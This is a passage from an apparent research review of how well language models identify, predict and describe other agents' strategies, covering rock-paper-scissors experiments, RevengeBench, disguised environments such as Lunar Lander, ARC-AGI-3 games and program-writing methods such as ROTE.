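When the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, all seven configurations got worse at identifying statistical players, and nearly all got worse at identifying reactive ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 87% to 66% on statistical players and from 70% to 42% on reactive ones. A lack of evidence cannot explain the decline, because a model could have ignored everything after round 100 and done as well as it did with the short record.

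The layout of the record also affected accuracy. When Wang and colleagues put the 100-round records into tables, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 72% to 98% on statistical players but fell from 58% to 29% on reactive ones. The tables apparently made it easier to count moves but harder to compare one round with the next. A score that changes this much with format partly measures how well a model handles long lists.

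The results are still much better than those in Wang and Liu, an earlier study with the same 19 players. In the earlier study, OpenAI's o3 named both players correctly in 57.5% and 41.5% of rounds in two matches between statistical players, but in only 0.5% of rounds when one player was reactive. That study ran only one match of each type, and the models could look back at no more than 50 rounds. The later study used newer models and added the instruction to look for reactions, so it is unclear what caused the improvement.

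A model can answer wrongly and still have picked up some information about a strategy. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play simple two-action games against opponents with fixed action probabilities. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical readouts, to estimate those probabilities from the models' internal activations. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked for the same probabilities. However, a similar readout of the raw move history did nearly as well, and the opponents didn't react to earlier moves. The result therefore suggests that models can lose track of a frequency between reading the moves and answering, but it doesn't show that they detect reactive rules without reporting them.

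### The right frequencies with the wrong rule

In a second experiment, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the two DeepSeek modes read 1,000 rounds between a statistical and a reactive player, named both, and wrote out the next 1,000. This let Wang and colleagues check whether a model that reproduces how often a player makes each move has also found the player's rule. They measured the difference in frequencies by total variation distance:

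$$\frac{|q_R - p_R| + |q_P - p_P| + |q_S - p_S|}{2}$$

Here $q$ is the true frequencies of rock, paper and scissors, and $p$ is the model's frequencies. A distance of 0.02 means that changing 2% of the moves would make the two sets of frequencies equal.

The models misidentified 282 strategies. In 118 of these cases (41.8%), the action frequencies were still within 0.02 of the correct ones, so a tester who compared only how often each action occurs would have accepted the answers as nearly perfect. In 175 cases (62.1%), the frequencies were within 0.10, but this looser threshold is less informative because some neighbours on the list of statistical players are only 0.083 apart.

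A description of a trained MiniGrid agent might correctly state that the agent turns right in 20% of its steps and moves forward in 60%, without identifying its strategy. An agent that follows the right-hand wall could have the same percentages as one that turns at random, because the percentages don't show when the agent turns.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the true history and asked for only the next move, so that earlier mistakes in a model's own continuation could not affect its answer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

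| Next move correct | DeepSeek Reasoner | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In all cases | 93.3% | 82.5% | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| When the model had named the player correctly | 97.2% | 89.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Once a model has correctly named a reactive player's strategy, it can predict the player's next move by applying a one-line rule to the opponent's last move. GPT-5-mini still got 30% of these predictions wrong. These models described strategies well but predicted moves badly, whereas Lu and colleagues found models that did the opposite. A correct strategy name is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out what the strategy implies.

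Models that named the wrong player still followed the correct rule more often than chance, probably because they had confused the correct player with a similar one. Marking only the name would give these answers no credit, even though they got parts of the behaviour right.

### Rules that reach further back

The third experiment used only DeepSeek Reasoner and made the rules harder. Some players choose the move that neither player made in the last round. Others choose the move that the opponent did not make in either of the last two rounds. When moves are random, each rule picks out exactly one move two-thirds of the time, so both give the model about the same amount of evidence. Yet the model continued the one-round rules more reliably than the two-round ones. It seems to have had more trouble looking further back than tracking both players.

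The model still named the two-round players accurately. Its drop was in a strict score, which passes a block of 100 rounds only if every move governed by the rule is correct. A model that gets each of 100 moves right 99% of the time would pass only 37% of blocks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366), so a small rise in errors can cause a large drop in the strict score.

A follow-up removed the game altogether. The models read a sequence of the letters A, B and C, in which the probabilities for the next letter depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters, and then continued it. In some prompts they also received the table of probabilities. Wang and colleagues scored each continuation by how much better the true rule explains it than the overall letter frequencies do:

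$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\Big[\ln q(\hat{x}_t \mid s_t) - \ln q_{\text{uni}}(\hat{x}_t)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is a letter the model wrote, $s_t$ is the letters just before it, $q$ is the true rule, and $q_{\text{uni}}$ is the overall letter frequencies. Suppose each letter makes up a third of the sequence, but A has a probability of 0.8 given the letters just before it. Writing A then adds ln(0.8/0.333) ≈ 0.88 to the sum, and writing a letter with a probability of 0.1 subtracts about 1.20.

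Scores were often positive when the next letter depended on one to four earlier letters, so the models were using more than frequencies. With eight letters, the scores of most models dropped sharply, and some became negative. Neither a longer sequence nor the table of probabilities reliably fixed this.

Part of the drop was unavoidable for models without the table. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible eight-letter histories, but the longest sequences had 2,048 letters, so they could include what follows at most 2,040 of them. At least 69% of the rule was therefore missing. A sequence of that length contained about 25 examples of each four-letter history. But Wang and colleagues showed that a simple program could extract more information from the same sequences. It counted what followed each history, used a shorter history where the full one had not appeared, and came closest to the true probabilities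 at order eight.

With the table, the models had all the information they needed, but for every letter they had to find the right row among thousands and draw from it at random. A short script can do this instantly. Failure at this task is weak evidence about whether a model could describe an agent's strategy in a paragraph.

### From scripted players to trained agents

Wang and colleagues' reactive players never break their rules. Trained agents often do, but these exceptions alone should not make the rules hard to find. Suppose a player follows a rule 90% of the time and makes each of the other two moves 5% of the time. Each move that fits the rule multiplies the odds of the rule over random play by 2.7, and each exception multiplies them by 0.15. After nine moves that fit and one that doesn't, the odds favour the rule by 2.7⁹ × 0.15 ≈ 1,144 to 1.

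The list of candidates matters more. The prompt named only three of the 27 possible rules that assign one reply to each of the opponent's three moves. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible rules if the reply depends on both players' last moves, and about 4 × 10³⁸ if it depends on both players' last two moves. Nobody could list the strategies available to a Crafter agent, so a model describing one has to propose the right strategy before it can check it.

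Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, tested how hard this step is. Their system used GPT-4o to write guesses about an opponent's strategy, score each guess by how well it predicted the next moves, and play accordingly. The opponents were seven bots that followed their rules 90% of the time. Two changed their behaviour depending on whether they had just won, lost or tied. Both the system and people did only modestly better than chance against these two, with people winning about 40% of rounds.

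When Cross and colleagues supplied the true strategy, the system won more than 80% of rounds against both opponents. It did nearly as well with a list of all seven strategies. Neither keeping more guesses nor making them more random helped. A hint to check whether the opponent's behaviour depended on the last result raised the win rates to 67% and 72%. GPT-4o could recognise these rules when given them, but rarely generated them on its own.

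The list and the hint about reactions in Wang and colleagues' prompt therefore removed the part of the task that was hardest for GPT-4o. SySLLM's list of ten topics gives a similar hint, which helps if the agent's distinctive habit falls under one of them. With trained agents, language models would probably do worse at finding a strategy than the rock-paper-scissors accuracies suggest, and better at checking one, since a model that can run code could do the checking exactly.

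### Tests that allow code

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, removed the list of candidates and let the models run code. Their targets are 75 programs that language models had written to compete in five games, including poker, a snake game and tank battles. In each of five rounds, the model under test gets records of 20 matches and a terminal. It can also write up to five opponents designed to push the target into revealing situations. It then submits a program that should act as the target does, and the researchers compare the two programs' actions in matches the model has not seen. The score is

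$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

$D_0$ is the average difference between the target's actions and those of a simple starter program, and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest difference the model reached in any round. If the difference falls from 0.50 to 0.15, the model has closed 70% of the gap.

The twelve models closed between 34% (OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the gap. These scores use each model's best round, so they somewhat overstate performance. Depending on the model, the final program was worse than an earlier attempt for between 16% and 55% of targets.

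Scores also varied by game. In poker, GPT-5's programs differed from the targets by 0.05 on average, while randomly chosen programs from other competitors differed by 0.24. In the tank game, randomly chosen programs differed by only 0.10, and three of the four models compared produced programs that differed by more. A program can resemble the target in that game just because most competitors play alike, much as the standard MountainCar strategy fits nearly any car that reaches the top.

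Rahmani and colleagues got better results from GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex coding tool when they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, which cut the average difference from 0.12 to 0.08. GPT-5 ran at low effort in the rock-paper-scissors study, so it might have done better there at a higher setting.

Being able to design opponents helped only modestly. From recorded matches alone, GPT-5 reached an average difference of 0.16 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.26. When they could design opponents, these fell to 0.15 and 0.20. Ordinary play seems to reveal a lot about these programs, although different programs can play the same way.

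Rahmani and colleagues also replaced the match records with summaries written by a language model, and the models had to rebuild the target from those. GPT-5's average difference barely changed, at 0.17, and in the territory game Halite the summaries worked better than the records. GPT-5.4-mini's average difference rose from 0.23 to 0.35. So a written description can contain much of what is needed to reproduce a strategy, at least when a strong model reads it. This is better evidence for descriptions than approval from people who have watched two minutes of video, because a vague or wrong summary would lead to a program that acts differently from the target.

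Other 2026 studies also point towards giving models tools. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 played games with hidden rules. It averaged 53.8 on a normalised scale when it could run calculations and review its notes at will, and 48.2 when it just had its full history in the prompt. But those rules belong to the environment, not to another agent. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) reports that, when a known model had generated the data, AI agents searching for models of human thinking came closer to that model than the best of their starting models did. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) returns to rock-paper-scissors, using an automated search over programs.

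RevengeBench's targets are programs of at most about 440 lines, not trained networks. A network that learned by trial and error might not follow a strategy that can be written as such a short program. Language models also wrote the targets, so a language model may find their logic unusually easy to guess. For example, GPT-5 concluded that one snake program avoids unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and breaks ties in favor of vertical moves, which is how many programmers would write one.

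## Disguised and unfamiliar environments

Researchers have disguised well-known environments and built environments with new rules to tell apart what a model already knew and what it works out from a record.

A disguise, or obfuscation, hides an environment's name and usual format but leaves its dynamics unchanged. MountainCar, for example, would become two unlabelled numbers and three numbered actions, but the record would still show the car rocking back and forth. If a language model describes the rocking only when it is given the name, it was probably relying on memory of MountainCar.

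A game with new rules tests whether a model can infer them. If nobody has written about the game, a model that states its rules correctly must have worked them out from what it observed.

Both tests can mislead. A model may see through a disguise, which makes memory look less important than it is. Let $\Delta$ be the drop in accuracy that a perfect disguise would cause, and $\rho$ the share of prompts in which the model recognises the environment anyway. If recognition restores its full accuracy, the tester observes only

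$$(1-\rho)\,\Delta$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, a true drop of 30 percentage points would show up as a drop of 6. But a disguise can also cause a drop that has little to do with memory. The name "Lunar Lander" indicates that the craft is supposed to land, and a human reader would also lose that information if the name were hidden. When the rules are new, a model may fail because the record doesn't contain enough evidence to identify them.

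A sharper test would keep the environment's name but change one of its rules. For example, a tester could swap the effects of the two side engines in Lunar Lander and train an agent in that version. A language model that relies on its memory of the usual rules would explain the agent's engine use backwards, while one that reads the record closely would detect the swap. The tester could then tell whether the explanation came from memory or from the record.

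### Lunar Lander without its name

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (August 2026), used disguised environments to test how language models explain agents' failures. They collected 47 failures by trained agents in Frozen Lake and 44 in Lunar Lander, then asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to explain each one.

For Frozen Lake, the prompt contained the map before and after the agent's last move. For Lunar Lander, it listed the last 50 steps, each with eight state numbers, an action and a reward. In the published example, the craft is tilted by 0.51 radians (29°) and rotating at the start of the list. At the end it crashes with a tilt of 2.06 radians (118°) while firing its main engine. A good explanation would mention that the engine pushes the craft towards the ground at that angle.

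Each model explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long prompt that added the environment's documentation, producing 546 explanations. For another 132 explanations, the team disguised Lunar Lander by removing all references to its name from the short prompt and reversing the state representation. GPT-5 scored every explanation on correctness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, coherence and how well it followed the prompt. It judged correctness by comparing the explanation with one written by a person.

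When the environment was disguised, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. The other scores, including fluency, held steady or improved for all three models, most clearly in conciseness and following the prompt.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more directly on the trajectory. The claim about DeepSeek-R1 doesn't follow, because hiding the name should have made no difference if the model had relied on the trajectory all along. Its improvement when the name was hidden suggests that the name had been misleading it, or that the change was noise. The team describes the differences as relatively modest and reports no significance test for them.

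The disguise was also weak. The paper mentions no change to the action names, which include "Fire main engine", or to the rewards, which include Lunar Lander's usual −100 for a crash. If these stayed in the prompt, a model that knew the game could easily have recognised it. The team concedes that its changes may not have fully suppressed the model's prior knowledge.

Removing the name and reversing the state at the same time creates another problem. If the reversed numbers were harder for GPT-5 to process, its correctness would fall even if it had no prior knowledge of Lunar Lander. Testing each change separately would have settled this.

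The long prompts, which added the documentation to the undisguised prompts, improved correctness only for Llama 3.2, the smallest model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 may have gained nothing because they had already learned the documentation's contents in training. A disguised prompt that restated the same rules in new words would have been useful, because it would have supplied the missing information without the environment's familiar name.

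Using GPT-5 to judge its own answers could exaggerate its lead over the other two models. This matters less for the effect of the disguise, since any bias should apply to GPT-5's answers both with and without the name. Wording is a bigger worry, because model raters sometimes mistake different wording for a different meaning, as Belouadah and colleagues found. An explanation of the disguised flight might give "the fourth value" as the cause where the human explanation gives the tilt, and part of the drop in correctness could come from such differences.

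One author read all 678 explanations and found the judge "mostly reliable". Each explanation had six scores, 4,068 in total, but the paper doesn't report how many the author disagreed with. The team calls this review a plausibility check.

Crashes also have a limited range of causes. A model could write "It came in too fast and lost its balance" without reading the record, and that would be a fair account of many of the 44 crashes. Scoring each explanation against a different crash would show how much of its correctness was specific to the flight it described.

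### Recovering structure from unlabelled records

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, a system in which a language model writes a program that simulates an environment. In a simpler test, described in an appendix, the team disguised the environment more thoroughly. They showed the model only actions and the observations that followed them, and gave the observations a generic label. They withheld the environment's name, any description of it, the rewards and the signals that an episode had ended. The model then had to describe the possible states, the actions and the objects.

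Six and colleagues did this in seven environments, with three sets of recordings for each. Five of the environments were MiniGrid levels. The sixth was Block, in which a gripper rearranges six numbered blocks in three columns but observes only the column it is at and the block it holds. The seventh was an easy version of MineSweeper.

| Environment | Observation format and actions | Objects and rules |
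| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Right in all runs | Walls and floor right, but the agent's marker taken for a fixed object |
| Corners | Right in all runs | Agent and goal confused in most runs |
| Lava | Right in all runs | Lava noticed but never identified as a hazard |
| Four Rooms | Right in all runs | Agent's marker taken for a fixed object, a door or the goal |
| Unlock | Right in all runs | Key, door states and the action that opens the door right in most runs |
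| Block | Right in all runs | Blocks, stacks, picking up, putting down and the limited view right in all runs |
| MineSweeper | Number of actions right, their effects wrong | Game never identified |

The mistake about the agent's marker has a simple cause. MiniGrid observations are drawn from the agent's point of view, so the agent always occupies the same cell. Here are three successive views from the Lava recordings, in which 1 is floor, 2 is wall, 11 is lava and 12 is the agent:

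| First view | After one step forward | After another step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 |
| 1 1 12 | 11 1 12 | 1 11 12 |
| 1 1 1 | 11 1 1 | 1 11 1 |

The 12 never moves, while the strip of 11s slides towards it. Without the key to the numbers, a model cannot tell from these views whether a strip is approaching a fixed object or the agent is approaching a strip. The first reading is reasonable, but a model that mistakes the agent for a door cannot say where the agent goes, so it cannot describe the agent's strategy. A sentence in the prompt would fix this, and SySLLM's captions avoid the problem by mentioning the agent explicitly.

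Missing evidence also explains the result for lava. Lava is dangerous because touching it ends the episode without a reward, and the team had withheld information about both episode endings and rewards. In Unlock, the model could see an object disappear from the floor and a door change state, so it had evidence of what the key was for.

In MineSweeper, two of the three runs found that every observation contains exactly four ones and nine zeros. This follows from the encoding and gives no information about mines. The 13 digits consist of four groups, for example one for the row of the last click, and each group contains a single 1. Supplying the original label didn't help either, as one run still concluded that the game was about matching pairs of cards.

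These results show that the model could recover a lot without being told the environment's name, but they don't rule out that it used what it had learned about MiniGrid in training. Six and colleagues use Block to argue that the model did not recall the structure from training, because they wrote that partially observable version themselves. Even Block supports only a modest claim, since it is a variant of Blocks World, a classic AI problem, and a model could have learned from its training data what stacks and grippers do. The limited view of one column at a time is more distinctive, and the model identified it in every run. The team judged the answers qualitatively, without a numerical score.

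Block also shows how an assumption can look like an inference. If the gripper tries to move past the end of the row, it stays where it is. The gripper never tries this in the 780 recorded steps, so the recordings fit equally well with a rule that moves it round to the other end. When the language model wrote simulators from these recordings, eight of ten had the correct rule before the system had interacted with the environment. The team rightly declines to count this as learning from data, since the model may default to rules that stop things at an edge. The other two used the wraparound rule, and the agents that planned with them failed every test episode.

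In a separate experiment, the team replaced the meaningful names of environments and objects with less informative labels. Pinductor's performance fell in every environment tested, so the names had been useful. Yet the model's output still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs. This shows that renaming is not enough to hide a famous environment, although it doesn't prove that the model relied on what it remembered. It also makes it more likely that the models in the Lunar Lander study recognised the game.

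### Judging progress in an unfamiliar task

Describing a strategy often involves judging which steps bring an agent closer to its goal. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, ICLR 2025) studied whether language models can make such judgments without training for the task. The experiments used web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and the simulated robot-arm tasks in MetaWorld.

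The team first tested whether the model understood the environment's dynamics. Given an observation and an action, the model had to pick the true next observation over a random one. In another version, it had to pick the action that connected two successive observations. Guessing would be right half the time. The model did relatively poorly on both versions, and the team concluded that its grasp of the dynamics was unreliable.

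It was much more useful as a source of rewards. The team showed a language model two observations and asked which showed more progress. It then fitted a reward function $r$ to the answers using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of preferring observation $o_1$ to $o_2$:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}$$

If the first observation's reward is 2 points higher, for example, the model should choose it 88% of the time. Agents trained on these rewards did well across the four domains. In a gridworld with a key, a door and a goal, the reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door.

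A model can identify picking up the key as progress without having seen any agent play. Klissarov and colleagues also found that the rewards agreed better with the value estimates of well-trained agents than with those of agents early in training. This suits training a new agent better than describing an existing one. The model's judgments of progress match what a good agent would pursue, which adds to the risk of assuming that every agent plays well.

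The method did poorly on a MetaWorld task called sweep-into, where the trained agents succeeded only 15% of the time. The language model, PaliGemma, had a perplexity of 16.03 on captions of images from the task, which means it was about as uncertain about each next word fragment as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones.

The team fine-tuned PaliGemma on images with captions written by GPT-4o. A few passes through about 100 pairs greatly improved the agents' success and only slightly lowered scores on most general tests. When the team fine-tuned PaliGemma to imitate an expert's actions, it lost general knowledge whenever it improved substantially on the task. Such a model might act well but would be useless for writing descriptions.

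PaliGemma's main difficulty with sweep-into was probably recognising what was in the picture. Fine-tuning it on captions fixed much of the problem, and a caption of a single image does not show what an action does. The fine-tuned model was no longer zero-shot, however. Klissarov and colleagues instead present sweep-into as a case of missing knowledge about an unfamiliar domain. A model that describes an agent's strategy from raw images could also fail to recognise what is in them, and a good captioner might then help more than a better account of the physics.

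### Games whose rules nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 turn-based games that people designed to be unlike existing games. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how the rules extend from one level to the next.

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. A disguise is meant to stop a model from recognising a familiar environment, but these models commonly mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Sokoban, Breakout, CoinRun and MiniGrid.

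Opus 4.7 also won a level with a wrong theory. In the game KA59, it believed that clicking teleported its character, and it finished the first level in 37 actions. The win made this false rule look right, and Opus 4.7 never recovered from the mistake on the second level, which depended on matching shapes and pushing.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, November 2026) looked more closely at how such rules survive, using a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. One example comes from LS20, a game in which the player must reach a goal that opens only when a figure called the key matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain tiles changes the key.

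In one play, the model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key, and the screen flashed because the key now matched the goal. The model concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened, as it would have whether the plus was an item to collect or a tile that turned the key. The model realised its mistake nine replies later. Stepping on the plus again would have shown which it was, since a collected plus would be gone and a turning tile would turn the key again. In nine of 18 recordings of human players, the player turned the key again before entering the goal, though not necessarily to test anything.

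The team then selected plays in which the model got stuck on a level that could usually be completed. The model stated a possible rule in all 50 plays of one batch. It tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, tested part of it in 25, and did not test it in 14. In 32 plays it carried on despite evidence against its view.

These counts are not very reliable. A second reader, working blind, found a test in 21 of 32 plays, while the first reader had found a test in only eight of the same 32. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.31). All 50 plays were failures, so the counts don't show whether the model tested its rules more often when it succeeded. The model's programs provide firmer evidence. Of 9,170 programs it wrote in 100 other plays, 145 contained a function for predicting the next state, and only six of those compared the predictions with what had happened.

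Training the model to test its rules did not help it play. Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned it on 736 replies that contained checks, then had the old and new versions play 30 games that were not used in training. Among replies that defined a rule in code, the share that also checked it against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but completed levels fell from 141 to 55. The typical reply became more than three times as long, and each game had a time limit, so the checks may have used up time that the model needed for playing. Every training example contained a check, so the model could not learn when a check was worthwhile.

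Luck also played a large part. The team restarted four failed plays from a point before the failure and let the model continue ten times from each. The model completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts without help. A single bad result, in a game or a description, is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do the task.

### What current models can do

The strongest models now play these games far better. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that frontier models scored under 1% at launch. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

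The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) explains that a model in the standard setup keeps the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize preferred a simple common setup because it makes weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer.

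With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own. When ARC Prize let it run code, it also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed. Language models in general are therefore not limited to untested guesses like those in the November study, which are typical of one smaller model and perhaps of older ones.

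Agents don't seem to need a program of the rules to play well either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games. In one version, GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep only a written account of the rules, though it could still run code. At its highest effort, it completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

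However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, so the model's training data may have included discussions of them. ARC Prize's reported scores for Astra come from games that are not public, so they are better evidence of inference.

### Why playing a game is not describing a player

A model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 has shown that it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which removes one obstacle to describing the agents that play them. It may still be unable to describe another player's strategy.

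The main difference is that a description of a strategy should fit the agent, including its mistakes, whereas a player's account of the rules should fit the game. In KA59, Opus 4.7 played the second level as if clicking teleported things, which it does not. A description of its strategy would have to include that false belief, because the belief explains its moves. A describing model that knows the true rules might instead mistake those moves for clumsy attempts at pushing.

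A player can also gather its own evidence, for example by stepping on the white plus again to see what happens, whereas a describing model usually has to work with a fixed set of recordings. If the agent always walked straight to the goal after the first flash, the recordings do not show whether it had learned what the plus does. The describing model can only report this uncertainty or request an episode in which that knowledge would change what the agent does.

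A player can also win without putting its knowledge into words. At the same maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes and 98.6% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning. The notes apparently left out some of what helped it win, or recorded it in a form Astra could not easily use later. Astra also wrote the notes for itself, so a good description for a human reader would need more explanation.

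The ARC-AGI-3 studies used language models to analyse other players, but the models had a lot of help. For the May analysis, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding models compare the players' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The readers in the November study were also language models, and they had the games' source code and the players' written reasoning. The two readings still differed on how often the player had tested its rules.

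A trained reinforcement learning agent leaves no written reasoning to consult. Records of two agents that succeed by different methods would be a good test of a language model's descriptions, as in MountainCar. In a game with new rules, the model would also be unable to rely on a textbook strategy.

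## Descriptions turned into programs, automata and reward functions

A description such as "the agent patrols the room" doesn't specify which way the agent turns at a wall or what it does when a block is in its path. A program that patrols has to specify both, and a researcher can run it in the situations the agent faced and count how often it chooses the same action as the agent. Several teams therefore have language models write descriptions that a computer can run, such as reward functions that the agent might be maximising or programs that choose actions. The language model proposes candidates, and a score computed from the recorded behaviour determines which ones are kept.

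These methods go beyond plain zero-shot description. The language models still get no training for the task, but the systems around them generate dozens or even thousands of candidates, score each one and discard most of them. Some also need more than a record of the agent, such as a simulator for training new agents. In return, the final description has passed a test that was not applied to SySLLM's summaries.

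### Weighing candidate programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* presents ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). Whereas Lu and colleagues asked a language model directly for the next action, ROTE uses one to write a Python program that could have produced the whole record of behaviour, then runs the program to get predictions. The paper argues that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then going, so an observer can often predict it without working out anyone's goals or beliefs.

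Each program stands for an agent with a small memory:

$$\lambda = (\mathcal{S}, s_0, \pi, u)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of internal states, $s_0$ is the initial one, $\pi$ picks an action for each internal state, and $u$ updates the internal state after each action and observation. An agent that walks back and forth along a row needs two internal states, "heading left" and "heading right", and switches between them at a wall. These states are latent because the record contains only the steps, so the program has to define them explicitly.

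ROTE samples 30 programs and weights each one by Bayes' rule. With $h$ for the record so far and $|A|$ for the number of possible actions, the rule is

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\lambda) \prod_{i} p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda), \qquad p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon & \text{if } \lambda \text{ outputs } a_i \\ \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

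The noise term $\epsilon$ keeps a single unexpected step from ruling out a good program. The prior is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text when writing it, so the model's general knowledge gives natural-looking programs a higher prior. Prior knowledge and evidence are separate factors here, rather than mixed together as in a prose summary, and enough evidence can outweigh the prior.

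Suppose an agent walks left along the bottom wall of a grid with six possible actions, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. One candidate program patrols the walls clockwise, and the other walks left and right along a row. The prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the clockwise patrol. Both programs predict every step to the left, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 until the agent reaches the corner and turns back to the right. The left-right program gave that step a probability of 0.9 and the clockwise program gave it 0.02, so the odds shift by a factor of 45, to about 11 to 1 in favour of the left-right program. A second step to the right raises them to about 506 to 1.

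A program's weight shows only how it compares with the other candidates. If one program gets 8 of 20 steps right, another gets 6, and their priors are equal, the better one gets 99.95% of their combined weight, even though it was wrong 12 times. ROTE replaces some bad candidates, but its threshold is so low that a program that predicts one step in 20 correctly can stay. A user should therefore look at a program's accuracy as well as its weight.

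### How well the programs predicted

The team tested ROTE in two environments. Construction is a 10 × 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks, and the team wrote ten agents for it by hand. Some patrol in simple patterns and others plan routes, for example to carry a green block to a corner. Ten people also played in Construction, each acting out their own interpretation of the ten scripts. Partnr is a household simulator in which language-model agents do chores. There, ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools the agent would use next, but not the object it would use it on.

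The table compares ROTE with asking a language model directly for the action and with AutoToM, which guesses the agent's beliefs and goals and then works out the best action. Each figure is the method's best result across three small language models.

| Task | ROTE | Direct prediction | AutoToM | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted agents in Construction, several actions ahead | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
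| People in Construction, several actions ahead | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr, next tool | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

ROTE also significantly outperformed behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions. Direct prediction did no better than guessing on the human players, so ROTE's lead there reflects the weakness of direct prediction as much as the quality of the programs. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three models, which looks more like a failure to run than a failure to interpret the agents. The largest language model had 16 billion parameters, so a current model might do much better at direct prediction, and would presumably write better programs too.

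The comparison doesn't include a baseline that repeats the agent's last action. An agent patrolling left and right along an open row of ten squares makes nine moves between turns, so this baseline would predict its next move correctly eight times in nine. Even averaged over the next ten moves, its accuracy would be about 41%. The team did check whether ROTE was exploiting repetition, by correlating its accuracy with how often agents repeated actions (0.064) and revisited states (0.303). They call both correlations extremely low, which is fair for 0.064 but an overstatement for 0.303.

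A test on new maps gives better evidence that the programs capture a strategy. ROTE was given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior, then predicted the same agent's next ten actions on a different map, using the programs and weights from the first map. It was less accurate than on the original map but still beat every baseline. A program that encoded "left until the wall, then right" would still work after the walls moved, unlike one that had stored "seven steps left, then seven right".

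The team also reports that ROTE predicted human players as well as other people did. For scripted agents, the average difference between ROTE and people was not significant, although the people had first seen three extra trajectories from the same agent. ROTE predicted repetitive scripts better, such as going up if possible and otherwise down, while people were better at predicting the clockwise patrol and tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

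### Programs that run but describe badly

Working code can describe an agent poorly, and some of the published examples would mislead anyone who read them as descriptions. One program for Construction makes the agent move at random unless it is standing on a block with empty hands, in which case it interacts with the block. None of the ten scripts does this. A program for Partnr chooses "Explore" whenever that tool is available, so if the tool is always available, the code below for picking up and placing objects never runs. These programs may have had little weight in the final vote.

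ROTE can also have the language model summarise the trajectory in prose before writing code. One summary described a patrolling agent's behaviour as "essentially random exploration". Adding the summary step made little difference in Construction, but in Partnr it cut the best model's accuracy from 53.7% to 16.0%. The team attributes this drop to the summary removing details that the program needed, since Partnr's observations are already text. In RevengeBench, by contrast, summaries reduced GPT-5's accuracy very little.

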